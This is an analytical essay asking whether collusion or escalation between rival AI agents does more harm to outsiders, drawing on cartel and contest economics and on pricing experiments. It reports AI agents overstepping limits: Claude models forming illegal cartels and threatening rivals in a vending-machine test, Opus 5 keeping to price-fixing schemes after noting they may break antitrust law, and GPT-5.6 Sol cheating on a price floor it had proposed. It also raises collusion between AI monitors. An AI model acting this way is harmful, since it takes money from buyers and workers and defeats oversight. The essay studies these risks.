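# Collusion or escalation between rival AI agents: which is worse for the people left out?

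## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world with little human direction. Companies and individuals increasingly give agents work that sets the agents against one another, such as pricing goods, trading assets or negotiating. When rival agents act for rival owners, they can harm everyone else in two ways. They may stop competing and jointly take money from consumers, workers or the public. Or they may fight, and the damage may reach people who had no part in the conflict.

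Suppose two online shops sell the same poster, and each has an AI agent in charge of its prices and website. A poster costs either shop $10, and competition keeps the price at about $12. If the agents agree to charge $15, every customer pays about $3 more. If each agent instead tries to knock the other's shop offline, some customers find neither shop open. If the attack also overloads a hosting company that serves a pharmacy, people who have never bought a poster can't refill their prescriptions. Which should the customer fear more? The price increase is small and nearly certain, and the customer may never notice it. The attack may harm the customer a lot or not at all, and it can also harm people who aren't customers.

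Human sellers have used software to carry out a price-fixing agreement. According to the charge summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, David Topkins and his co-conspirators fixed the prices of certain posters on Amazon Marketplace from September 2013 until about January 2014. They adopted specific pricing algorithms to do this and wrote code that instructed their software to follow the agreement. Topkins agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine.

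The attack took place in Liberia, where a hacker for hire, Daniel Kaye, repeatedly flooded the network of the telecoms company Lonestar with traffic between October 2015 and February 2017. The chief executive of Lonestar's main competitor, Cellcom Liberia, funded and directed the campaign, according to *Lonestar successful in first ever “cyber-attack” claim in the Commercial Court* (2023) by Brick Court Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented Lonestar. Prosecutors said at Kaye's sentencing that Cellcom hoped to poach Lonestar's dissatisfied customers, as Bloomberg Law's *Hacker Gets 32 Months for Attacks on Liberian Phone Company* (2019) reports. The plan could therefore only work if those customers got worse service. It is less clear how far the damage went beyond them. Prosecutors spoke of outages across Liberia in 2016, but Krebs on Security's *Did the Mirai Botnet Really Take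 Liberia Offline?* (2016) found no evidence for press claims that the whole country had lost its connection.

In both cases people made the decision and software carried it out. With AI agents, the software may make the decision too. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes both price-fixing and mutual sabotage in a single research programme.

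### Terms

- A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. In the example, each shop's owner is a principal.
- An outsider is a person affected by what rival agents do who neither directs one of them nor agreed to the outcome.
- Collusion is coordination between agents that ought to be competing, at the expense of someone outside the arrangement. It is explicit if the agents communicate and tacit if they never do.
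- Escalation is a sequence in which rivals answer each other with growing effort to damage, block or outspend one another.
- Independent rivalry is competition in which each agent tries to win by offering outsiders a better deal, without coordinating with its rivals or attacking them.

This working definition of an outsider plainly covers the poster buyers, the pharmacy's patients and Lonestar's subscribers, but there are harder cases, such as a shareholder in one of the shops who also buys posters. The condition about agreement matches how *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes the bystanders of AI assistants, as people who never consented to the system's effects on them.

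Most definitions of collusion include secrecy, and many readers will assume intent, but neither fits AI agents well. A simple trading algorithm has nothing that a court would readily call an intention. Tacit and explicit collusion are also harder to tell apart when agents can signal in ways people wouldn't recognise as communication, or act alike because they have a common origin. Two copies of one model, each told to price posters, might both settle on $15 without exchanging messages. The customer would still pay the extra $3, so the definition above depends on who bears the expense.

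Collusion, independent rivalry and escalation can be placed on one scale, the intensity of rivalry, which measures how hard agents compete. Full collusion is at one end, where the agents behave like a single seller. Independent rivalry covers the middle, from sluggish to fierce. Escalation lies beyond that, with all-out conflict at the far end.

The scale is useful, but it hides a change in the kind of effort agents make. Somewhere past the middle, an agent stops improving its own offer and starts undermining its rival's ability to make one. The scale also describes a relationship between particular agents at a particular time, so a single group can occupy two places on it at once. For instance, three sellers might fix a price among themselves and attack a fourth that undercuts them.

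A place in the middle doesn't guarantee that every outsider is safe either. Independent rivalry is good for customers more or less by definition, since it consists of making them better offers, but it doesn't protect the warehouse worker whose wages a shop cuts to reach $12.

### Why a price war is not escalation

An ordinary price war resembles escalation. Each seller answers the other's cut with a deeper one, and both may regret starting, but the two cases differ in who bears the losses.

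Suppose the two poster shops start at $15, sell 1,000 posters a month between them, and undercut each other down to $12. The shops lose $3,000 a month on those sales, and the buyers save the same amount. Suppose the lower price also brings in 200 more buyers a month. The shops earn $2 on each of these sales, or $400, and the new buyers get a poster worth more to them than the $12 they paid. Overall, the shops are $2,600 a month worse off and the buyers are more than $3,000 better off. A pricing agent in Anthropic's tests wrote to its rivals that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", which is true if "everyone" means the sellers. When a different Amazon seller admitted to fixing the prices of DVDs, the Department of Justice's *Amazon Marketplace Seller Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing DVDs and Blu-ray Discs* quoted an official who said consumers deserved "the benefits of competitive pricing".

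Some price wars do hurt outsiders. A seller with enough money can price below cost until its rival closes and then charge what it likes, so buyers repay the discount later. But in an ordinary price war, buyers keep every dollar the sellers lose on a poster, while money spent on hiring someone like Kaye reaches no customer.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report by more than forty researchers, gives the most widely used classification of how groups of AI agents go wrong. It sorts these failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate or compete, and by whether their objectives are the same, partly overlapping, or completely opposed.

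If the agents share one objective, and we want them to cooperate, the failure is miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment with two language models, one trained on American driving rules, which have drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which in the experiment had them pull left. The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Miscoordination can hurt outsiders, such as a patient in an ambulance, but the agents are not rivals, and the researchers expect better general capabilities to fix much of it. They do not expect the same for conflict and collusion, where the problem is the agents' goals and more capable agents may produce worse outcomes.

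They use "conflict" to mean a failure to cooperate between agents whose interests partly overlap and partly clash. Formally, it is any outcome in such a setting that lies off the Pareto frontier, which means that some other outcome would make at least one agent better off without making any other worse off. This definition is broader than that of escalation above. It includes wars and lawsuits, and also fishing fleets that empty a shared lake without attacking each other.

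Collusion is cooperation where we do not want it. The standard example is collusion between sellers in a market, because buyers benefit when sellers compete. Several schemes for keeping AI safe also depend on systems not cooperating. For instance, if one model checks another's work, the two could collude to let faults through.

Cooperation between AI systems can count as a failure, although much of the research on it looks only at how to increase it. To call off an attack on each other, the two poster agents have to communicate, predict what the other will do and make promises that the other can rely on. The same abilities would let them fix the price at $15. Training that makes agents better at keeping the peace may also make them better at forming cartels, because the abilities themselves don't determine how they are used.

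The definition of conflict covers only the agents' own outcomes, which is a problem when comparing the two harms. Both poster shops would do better at $15 than at $12, so if only the sellers count, the price war lies off the Pareto frontier and a well-run cartel lies on it. Hammond and colleagues avoid classing the price war as a conflict because they first ask whether we want these agents to cooperate, which brings in the buyers' interests. Their description of collusion also includes injury to another party, but their definition of conflict does not. Two agents could ruin each other and harm nobody else, or lose little in a fight that cuts off a hospital, and both cases would be labelled conflict. Finding out whether collusion or conflict is worse for outsiders therefore requires adding up the outsiders' losses separately.

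### Why the same agent has a reason to do either

Both harms can come from one simple objective. Let *G* be what an agent's principal gains from an action, *C* what the principal loses by it, including any penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, and *L* what outsiders lose. An agent that maximises its principal's resources picks the action with the largest *G* − *C*, without counting *L*. It might improve its offer, agree with its rival to raise prices, or damage the rival and take the customers who leave.

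*L* can enter the principal's calculation only through *C*, when somebody makes the principal pay for it. Competition law tries to do this. Under the statute in the Topkins case, the maximum fine can rise to twice the gain from the crime or twice the loss to its victims. Even a fine of twice the victims' loss covers that loss on average only if the chance of getting caught is at least one half. In the Liberian case, Lonestar claimed a loss of $47 million and recovered just under $4.5 million, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Lonestar wins just under $4.5m for Orange cyber attacks*. The damages covered Lonestar's lost profit and what it spent on responding to the attacks. They did not cover the share of *L* that fell on subscribers, who had months of slow data but were not claimants.

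Yang and colleagues tested what happens when an AI assistant's objective excludes outsiders. They built small grid worlds containing walls, boxes, a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant that could move the boxes. They trained the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, roughly the degree to which a person's own actions determine where they end up. The objective did not include the bystander's empowerment, which the researchers measured separately. Compared with a reference assistant in the same world, the trained one reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the condition. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed fixed, so the layout alone can't explain the harm.

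These are toy worlds, and the simulated people in them never adapt to what the assistant does. The worlds also contain no rival, but I think that makes the result more telling for the present question, because an agent can harm bystanders merely by ignoring them, even before competition gives it a further reason to harm them.

Whether an agent tries collusion or attack will depend partly on what it needs from others. Collusion takes at least two willing sellers who trust each other not to undercut, whereas one seller can attack alone. Cellcom needed a hacker and a budget for its campaign against Lonestar. Lonestar did not attack back, so strictly the campaign was an attack and not an escalation. An attack becomes an escalation when the victim has an agent that retaliates.

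There is some evidence that collusion and escalation occur together. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI models run competing vending-machine businesses. After Anthropic introduced training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents, Claude formed illegal cartels in the test and also threatened its rivals. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left out both kinds of training for a later model, Opus 4.8. So a profit goal gives an agent a reason to collude or attack, but whether it does so depends a good deal on how its developer trained it.

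Collusion and escalation cause different kinds of harm. Collusion mostly moves value from buyers to sellers, though some value is lost because higher prices prevent some trades. Escalation destroys value because the rivals spend resources on the fight and cause damage, which can spread to people who never dealt with either side.

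## What collusion between agents takes from people outside it

Suppose nobody buys a product at $100, and each dollar off the price sells one more unit a day. Every unit costs its seller $20. Because all the sellers offer the same product, if they compete independently they undercut one another until the price reaches $20, and buyers take 80 units a day.

Buyers gain the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, which is called their surplus. The keenest buyer would have paid almost $100 and so gains almost $80, while the least keen gains nothing. The average gain is $40 a unit, so on 80 units buyers gain $3,200 a day.

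If the sellers' agents collude fully, they choose the price that maximizes (P − 20) × (100 − P), as a single seller would. That price is $60, halfway between the cost and the price at which sales stop. The table also shows a half-successful cartel that raises the price only to $40.

| | Independent rivalry | Partial collusion | Full collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 | $40 | $60 |
| Units sold | 80 | 60 | 40 |
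| Buyers' surplus | $3,200 | $1,800 | $800 |
| Sellers' profit | $0 | $1,200 | $1,600 |
| Deadweight loss | $0 | $200 | $800 |

Full collusion costs buyers $2,400 a day, or $1.50 for every dollar the sellers gain. Buyers pay a $40 overcharge on each of the 40 units they still buy, so $1,600 goes to the sellers. The other $800 is deadweight loss, which no seller receives. It falls on people who were willing to pay between $20 and $60 and now go without.

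The half-successful cartel earns three quarters of the full cartel's profit and costs buyers $1,400. Deadweight loss grows with the square of the overcharge, because a small price increase drives away only people who barely wanted the product. So a weak cartel mostly transfers money from buyers to sellers, and the amount of trade it prevents becomes large only as the overcharge grows.

### Wages, quality and divided markets

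Employers' agents can collude to lower wages, just as sellers' agents can collude to raise prices. Suppose an hour of work is worth $80 to any employer, and at a wage of W dollars people offer W hours of work a day. Employers who compete for staff bid the wage up to $80. Workers then supply 80 hours and earn $3,200 more than the least they would have accepted. If the employers' agents act as a single employer, they choose the wage that maximises (80 − W) × W, which is $40. Workers then supply 40 hours, and their gain falls to $800. Employers gain $1,600, and the remaining $800 is lost to both sides because fewer hours are worked.

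The workers lose $2,400, the same amount as the buyers. Customers probably won't share the employers' gain, because fewer hours of work mean fewer goods to sell. The experiments described below all test sellers' agents, so the argument about wages rests on this arithmetic and on employers' agents having the same incentive.

Collusion can also hurt buyers without changing the price. Suppose the $20 product comes with a returns service that costs sellers $10 a unit and that every buyer values at $15. The agents agree to drop the service and keep the price at $20. Buyers now buy 65 units a day, and their daily surplus falls to about $2,110. They lose nearly $1,090 a day, even though comparing prices before and after would show no overcharge.

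Sellers may divide the market instead. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, summarises an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two agents built on language models sold the same two products. Each agent had lower costs than its rival for one product, and without communicating, each withdrew from the product its rival made more cheaply. Some of this is efficient, since the cheaper producer makes each product. But it leaves buyers with one seller for each product, and that seller has no reason to pass on the saving.

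### Why sellers don't need to talk

At $60, each of *n* equal sellers earns $1,600/*n* a day. Any one of them could cut its price to $59.99 and take nearly the whole $1,600. To see what might stop it, suppose every seller charges $60 until anyone cuts its price, and $20 forever after. Each seller only has to see the others' past prices to follow this strategy, so they don't need to exchange messages.

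Let δ be the weight a seller gives to tomorrow's profit compared with today's. A seller that keeps to $60 expects (1,600/*n*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which adds up to 1,600/(*n*(1 − δ)). A seller that cuts gets about 1,600 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to $60 pays if

1,600/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ 1,600, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

With two sellers, the weight has to be at least one half. At exactly one half, the profits of a seller that keeps to the high price are worth 800 + 400 + 200 and so on, which adds up to the 1,600 it could make by cutting its price. Three sellers need a weight of two thirds, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9.

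The $1,600 cancels out, so in this market a cartel at $30 needs the same patience as one at $60. But when products differ a little and buyers have preferences between them, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that the required weight rises with the target price, because a rival's high price leaves more business to take. They also give a formula for when a price cut may go unnoticed. Applied to two sellers in the example above, it gives a minimum weight of 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the chance that the rival detects the cut. The minimum is 0.5 if detection is certain and 0.8 if the chance is one in four.

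Software makes both conditions easier to meet because it can watch rivals' listed prices all day and change the seller's own within minutes. A seller that values next year's money at 90% of today's and resets its price daily gives tomorrow's money a weight of about 0.9997. At that weight, the condition, taken literally, would let more than 3,000 sellers hold a price of $60 together.

Sellers won't necessarily collude when the condition holds. Collusion can last under it, but so can charging $20 every day, because no seller gains by raising its price alone. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) make the general point that theory can identify which outcomes of a repeated game are sustainable, but not which one a given set of sellers will reach. We need experiments to find that out.

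### Laboratory markets

Most of these experiments use an artificial market that Calvano and colleagues (2020) adopted for studying pricing algorithms. In each period, every seller sets a price without knowing what the others will charge. Each unit costs the seller $1. Buyers prefer lower prices but also have their own tastes, so a one-cent cut wins some customers but not all. The competitive benchmark is the price at which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone. With two sellers, it is about $1.47, whereas a single owner of both would charge about $1.92.

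Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which prices are most profitable. Pairs of these programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other did too, and then both returned to the high price. Other economists have argued that some results of this kind occur because the programs stopped trying new prices too early. Fish and colleagues (2024) then replaced the programs with GPT-4, which needed no training in the market. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and said nothing about coordination. Prices ended above the competitive level, and were even higher when the prompt left out a reminder that cheaper sellers sell more.

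Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war was keeping prices up. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), they rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with text that expressed this fear. When they ran the market again from that point, prices rose. Garra repeated the main experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and got weaker results. Under the more collusive prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% went above what a single owner would charge. Under the other prompt, 29% ended above the competitive price.

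None of these agents could send messages. Anthropic's pricing game compared agents with and without that ability. In the game, three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on explicit minimum prices by the third round. Agents with no direct channel matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

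One reason may be that agents built on one model tend to make the same choice, as the two copies pricing posters did earlier. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a piece of their code the same name. But similarity can also ruin cooperation. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray, they all adopted the same strategy, betrayed at the same moment and earned less.

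#### Mixed models

Real competitors may well buy agents from different companies. Lee tested this case in a four-seller version of the market, where the competitive price is $1.33 and a full cartel would charge $2.05. He used the cheapest model from each of four families, kept their reasoning to a minimum, and ran every combination 20 times for 200 periods. The table's third column gives the share of a full cartel's extra profit that the sellers captured. The last column, converted from Lee's index of consumer surplus, compares the buyers' loss with their loss under a full cartel.

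| Sellers | Average price | Share of cartel's extra profit | Buyers' loss, relative to full cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 79% | 79% |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 72% | 119% |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% | 24% |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −15% | 111% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% | 101% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% | 6% |

A full cartel in this market takes about 65% of the buyers' surplus, compared with 75% in the worked example, so these are large losses. Buyers' losses also don't closely track sellers' gains. In 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT agents, prices drifted to between $2.80 and $3.20, so high that many buyers left and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. In four of the Gemini runs, the agents stayed at $3.00, the price they had all happened to open with, and described this as a cooperative equilibrium, though each was earning less than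 half its competitive profit. The buyers would have been better off under a successful cartel.

Mixing agents from different families didn't reliably protect buyers. They lost very little when the market had one agent from each family, but as much as under a full cartel when it had two Gemini and two Claude agents. Lee's explanation is that Gemini opens at the highest price and stops adjusting while prices are still high, so prices stay high if its partners also stop adjusting. The statistical evidence for particular mixtures is thin. On Lee's main test, none of the seven mixing effects remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons, although the effect of the four-way mixture does on a second test.

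The seller that leads the price up profits less than the one that follows. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79, and that six-cent difference shifted about a quarter of the cartel's extra profit from Gemini to DeepSeek. Gemini seldom retaliated. A regulator looking for the price leader would therefore find a seller that had gained less than its follower.

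#### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers. Their agents all ran on the same open DeepSeek model, with instructions to value future profit, and played ten runs of up to 1,000 periods in each condition. The published price elevations are 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, which looks like a steep decline towards competition.

Those percentages all use $1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. With more sellers, the competitive price is lower. The last two columns below come from solving the same demand equation for each number of sellers.

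| Sellers | Average price | Published elevation | Competitive price for that number | Elevation above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Prices still fall when the number of sellers rises from three to five, but the published percentages understate how far they remain above the competitive level. Three agents reached $2.00, the price a single owner of all three shops would charge. With five agents, prices did not settle within 1,000 periods. The $1.51 figure is the lowest of the five final prices, averaged over runs, so the typical buyer probably paid more.

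The agents also need time to settle. Two agents took about 195 periods, three took 208 and four took 542. Four sellers would therefore need a year and a half if a period is a day, but about nine hours if it's a minute.

#### What the agent can see

Bichler and colleagues kept the market fixed and changed how the agents were set up. All products were identical and every buyer chose the cheapest seller, which should make collusion hardest. In one set-up, each agent saw the full record of its own and its rival's prices and named one price every period. Buyers kept 15% of the available surplus when two such agents were paired. In another, each agent saw only a summary of its own results and, every 25 periods, set the probabilities that software used to draw its prices. Buyers kept 95% of the surplus with two of these agents.

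The researchers then changed one feature at a time in the market where buyers have their own tastes. Issuing probabilities made no difference. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the price elevation. Each test had only five runs, and the results varied a lot, but they suggest that two shops with the same model and similar instructions could charge very different prices because of a choice of data format that customers never see.

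### Vending machines on one street

In the markets above, an agent can do little except set a price. In Vending-Bench Arena, the vending-machine test from the previous section, an agent also deals with suppliers and customers and can email its rivals. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has run it on a series of models. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in an early round, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed the price of bottled water with a rival.

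According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate that competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' separate internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ this much about one time in ten, so the ranking is uncertain.

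The more surprising figure is for Opus 4.8, which formed a cartel in a third of the internal simulations. Anthropic had left out the training it blamed for earlier cartels, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found no sign of the deception and power-seeking that Andon Labs had seen in other recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 also lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena, so an owner choosing agents by profit would have picked a different one.

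In the most recent round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how the three ran vending machines on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50. According to the TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

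Opus 5 broke even more agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* counts 11 broken truces for Opus 5 across all runs, two for GPT and one for Kimi. At one point Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. It later moved towards similar schemes anyway, including proposals for price floors and for splitting the products between sellers.

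It also paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. A seller can refuse refunds without any agreement, so this isn't evidence of collusion by itself. But refusing is only profitable when customers can't easily switch to a seller who treats them better, and if sellers divided the products among themselves, customers would have no other seller to switch to.

### Pricing software in real markets

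Simulations don't measure what real buyers lose, and most of the field evidence is about older, simpler software. The best-known study, by Assad and colleagues (2024), looks at German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but didn't rise when only one had. This makes some innocent explanations less likely. If the software merely helped a station forecast demand, a single adopter should have gained too. If the programs were responding to each other, we'd expect margins to rise only when both stations used them.

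Other studies find harm without this symmetry. In Lee's summary, Brown and MacKay (2023) show that when some sellers can change their prices faster than others, they all charge more, and Musolff (2022) finds repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. So customers may pay more even where only some shops use the faster software.

In the American case about rents, by contrast, a single company's software recommended rents to many competing landlords. The Department of Justice sued the company, RealPage, over its use of those landlords' confidential data. A settlement the Department proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using rivals' recent non-public data to set rents. A settlement doesn't establish how much tenants overpaid, so the case provides no figure to compare with those from the experiments.

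Keppo and colleagues think one of their results supports the government's theory in the RealPage case. When one of two agents couldn't see its rival's past prices, the price elevation fell from 22% to 7%. But they hid ordinary posted prices, whereas that case concerned confidential data. A rule about confidential data wouldn't affect agents that read a public listings board, as Anthropic's did. And an online shop can't hide its prices from a rival without also hiding them from its customers.

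### Are such cartels too fragile to matter?

There is a good case that collusion between agents is fragile. Sol broke the price floor it had proposed. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one cut the price elevation from 22% to 10%, and that pairing a language model with a Q-learning program left it between 2% and 8%. Lee's four-way mixture cost buyers only 6% of what a full cartel would have, which in the worked example would be about $140 a day instead of $2,400. Real markets contain all these differences at once, and their sellers also face new entrants and changing costs.

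But a broken agreement doesn't necessarily bring back a competitive price. When Sol cheated, it cut the price of its drinks by one cent, and a buyer still paid 64 cents more than the drink had cost Sol. Further undercutting may have lowered the price later, but the first price cut mostly hurt the other sellers. The markets run by Lee's GPT agents never settled in any of the 20 runs. By the usual standard, collusion failed completely, but buyers did worse than under a stable cartel.

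A cartel that holds only some of the time still harms buyers in proportion to how often it holds. If the sellers in the worked example charge $60 one day in four and compete on the other days, buyers lose $600 a day on average. Human conspirators may need months to rebuild trust after a betrayal, whereas agents that can agree on a price floor within three rounds could form a new cartel quickly. The Arena results suggest that the new cartel may not last either.

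The mixture of old and new software may not last. Bichler and colleagues found that an agent built on a language model earned 71% to 72% of the industry's profit over 2,000 periods by undercutting four older kinds of learning program. This was good for buyers at the time. But a seller that keeps losing to such an agent has a reason to buy one, and once every seller has one, the difference in methods that kept prices down is gone. The agent's advantage largely disappeared against programs that could use its prices to work out what every alternative price would have earned, so sellers with those programs would have less reason to switch.

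Differences between agents that disrupted collusion among weaker models may also matter less with more capable ones. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their two-seller tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged about $2.31, well above what a single owner would charge. When one agent couldn't see its rival's prices, prices were still 42% above the competitive level, compared with 7% for the DeepSeek model. These figures come from only five runs per condition. Adding sellers may not reliably prevent high prices either. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, four agents with full price records all settled at the highest price the market allowed, while a group of three kept undercutting one another and starting again.

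These cartels can be broken deliberately. Instructing GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion lowered its prices to about $1.04, below the competitive level, but the owner writes the prompt and gains by leaving that instruction out. In Garra's tests, a warning in the prompt lowered prices part of the way, and deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level. As we would expect from the incentive described in the previous section, the agents colluded less once the buyers' loss became a cost to the sellers.

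I think the objection shows that $2,400 is not a reliable forecast for markets with many different sellers, where the loss could be a small fraction of that. But it doesn't hold for markets with two or three sellers that use similar agents and can see each other's prices. In experiments on such markets, prices repeatedly end up close to those of a full cartel, and the evidence from German petrol stations suggests that much simpler software can already push prices in that direction.

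## What a fight between agents costs people outside it

Unlike a cartel, a fight between two agents may not harm outsiders at all. For example, two shops may spend heavily on a trademark lawsuit that their customers never hear about. How much outsiders lose depends on what the rivals are fighting over, how much they spend, and how much each dollar spent harms other people. Economists have fairly exact answers about the spending, while the experiments with AI agents mostly show how fights start and whether they stop.

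### How much rivals spend

In a contest, rivals spend resources they can't get back to raise their chance of winning a prize. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón contrasts this with the usual subject of economics, in which people hold secure rights and trade them voluntarily. In the simplest version, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In a raffle, for example, someone who buys 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30% chance of winning, and nobody gets a refund.

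Let *V* be the value of the prize, *x* what one agent spends and *Y* what all its rivals spend. The agent expects to gain

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

An extra dollar of spending raises its expected winnings by *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)², so the agent goes on spending until that amount falls to one dollar. If there are *n* equal rivals, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and solving for *x* gives

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

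Together the *n* rivals spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. In the table, the prize *V* is $1,600 a day, the amount a single seller earned in the worked example on collusion.

| Rivals | Each spends | Together they spend | Each expects to come out ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $400 | $800 | $400 |
| 3 | $356 | $1,067 | $178 |
| 4 | $300 | $1,200 | $100 |
| 10 | $144 | $1,440 | $16 |

Each new rival lowers what each of the others spends but raises total spending. If two rivals tossed a coin for the prize, each would expect $800, twice what it would expect from fighting. But neither can gain by cutting its spending alone.

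In many fights, unlike in a raffle, a small advantage wins nearly everything. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) represents this with a number τ. An agent's chance of winning is proportional to its spending raised to the power τ, so τ = 1 gives the raffle. At τ = 1.5, two rivals together spend $1,200 fighting over the $1,600 prize, and at τ = 2 they spend all $1,600. Four rivals spend the prize's full value once τ reaches 4/3. An attack on a computer system may well have a high τ, since the agent that gains control can often shut the other out completely.

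The order of moves also affects how much agents spend. Agents can watch one another and respond within seconds, so they will often know what a rival has spent before they choose their own spending. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that when contestants move in sequence, even a small number of them together spend almost the full value of the prize, although two contestants spend the same as they would if they moved simultaneously. In fights with several battles, *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected total spending stays below the value of the prize. The upper limit depends on the smallest number of battles in which the fight can end, and it approaches the full value of the prize as that number grows.

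These results assume that contestants know what their effort costs and what it achieves. In laboratory contests, people tend to spend more than the raffle formula predicts. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows that contestants who overrate the effect of their own effort can together spend more than the prize is worth, though very high overconfidence in a small group lowers spending. In the raffle, two rivals together spend half the prize's value, whether it is worth $1,600 or $1.6 million. But when costs rise with the square of effort, *Success functions in large contests* (2024) finds that the share spent grows with the prize and can exceed 100%.

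An AI agent could also overspend for a simpler reason, which is that it ignores part of the cost. Suppose each of two agents counts only half of every dollar it spends, perhaps because its owner pays for computing time and the agent's instructions don't mention the bill. Each then spends $800, and together they spend $1,600, as much as the winner gets. If they count only a quarter of the cost, they spend $3,200 together, twice what the winner gets.

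The principals pay all this money. The spending harms outsiders only if it damages something they use or if the winner later recovers the money from them.

### What the rivals are fighting over

Let *s* be the damage that outsiders suffer for each dollar the rivals spend fighting. In the example market, where a unit costs $20 and competing sellers charge $20, the effect of a fight between two sellers looks like this:

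| What the two sellers do | Effect on outsiders, per day |
|---|---|
| Cut the price to $10, below cost | Gain $850 while it lasts |
| Fight to become the only seller | Lose $2,400 once one of them wins, plus $800 × *s* |
| Fight over something else worth $1,600 | Lose $800 × *s* |

In the price war, buyers take 90 units a day instead of 80, and their daily surplus rises from $3,200 to $4,050. The sellers lose $900 a day, $50 more than buyers gain, because the ten extra units cost more to supply than they are worth to the people who buy them. If one seller then gives up and the survivor charges $60, buyers' surplus falls $2,400 a day below the original $3,200, so each day under the survivor cancels almost three days of gains from the war. Buyers gain overall only if a new seller arrives soon or the war never leaves a single seller.

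This branch of economics began with the fight to become the only seller. In the middle of the twentieth century, economists counted only the deadweight loss as a cost of monopoly and treated the overcharge as a transfer. Their estimates were tiny, such as 0.07% of national output for the United States. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) recalls replying in a 1967 article that a firm that could gain a $100 monopoly profit by driving out its competitors would pay up to $99 to do it. If it spent the full $99, its accounts would show a profit of only $1.

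Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, used this idea to measure the cost of monopoly. He assumed that firms compete for a monopoly until the expected profit from trying is zero, so together they spend the entire overcharge on getting it. The cost to society is then the deadweight loss plus the overcharge. In his example of American airlines, with a straight-line demand curve, the deadweight loss was half the overcharge, as it is here ($800 and $1,600).

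Posner's assumption is extreme, since two rivals in a raffle spend only half the prize. But buyers lose $2,400 a day whether the sellers keep the $1,600 as a cartel, keep half of it after a raffle, or keep none of it, as Posner assumes. Once somebody has won, a fight for a monopoly is therefore at least as bad for buyers as a cartel, and the sellers do worse than in a cartel. Buyers may do better in the meantime if the sellers still compete on price during the fight. The figures treat each day's monopoly as a separate prize. If one victory secured the market for 100 days, the prize, the spending and the buyers' loss would all be 100 times larger.

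AI agents have shown some interest in prizes of this kind. In the vending-machine test, Claude Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's supplier, which would have given it control of the price without that competitor's consent.

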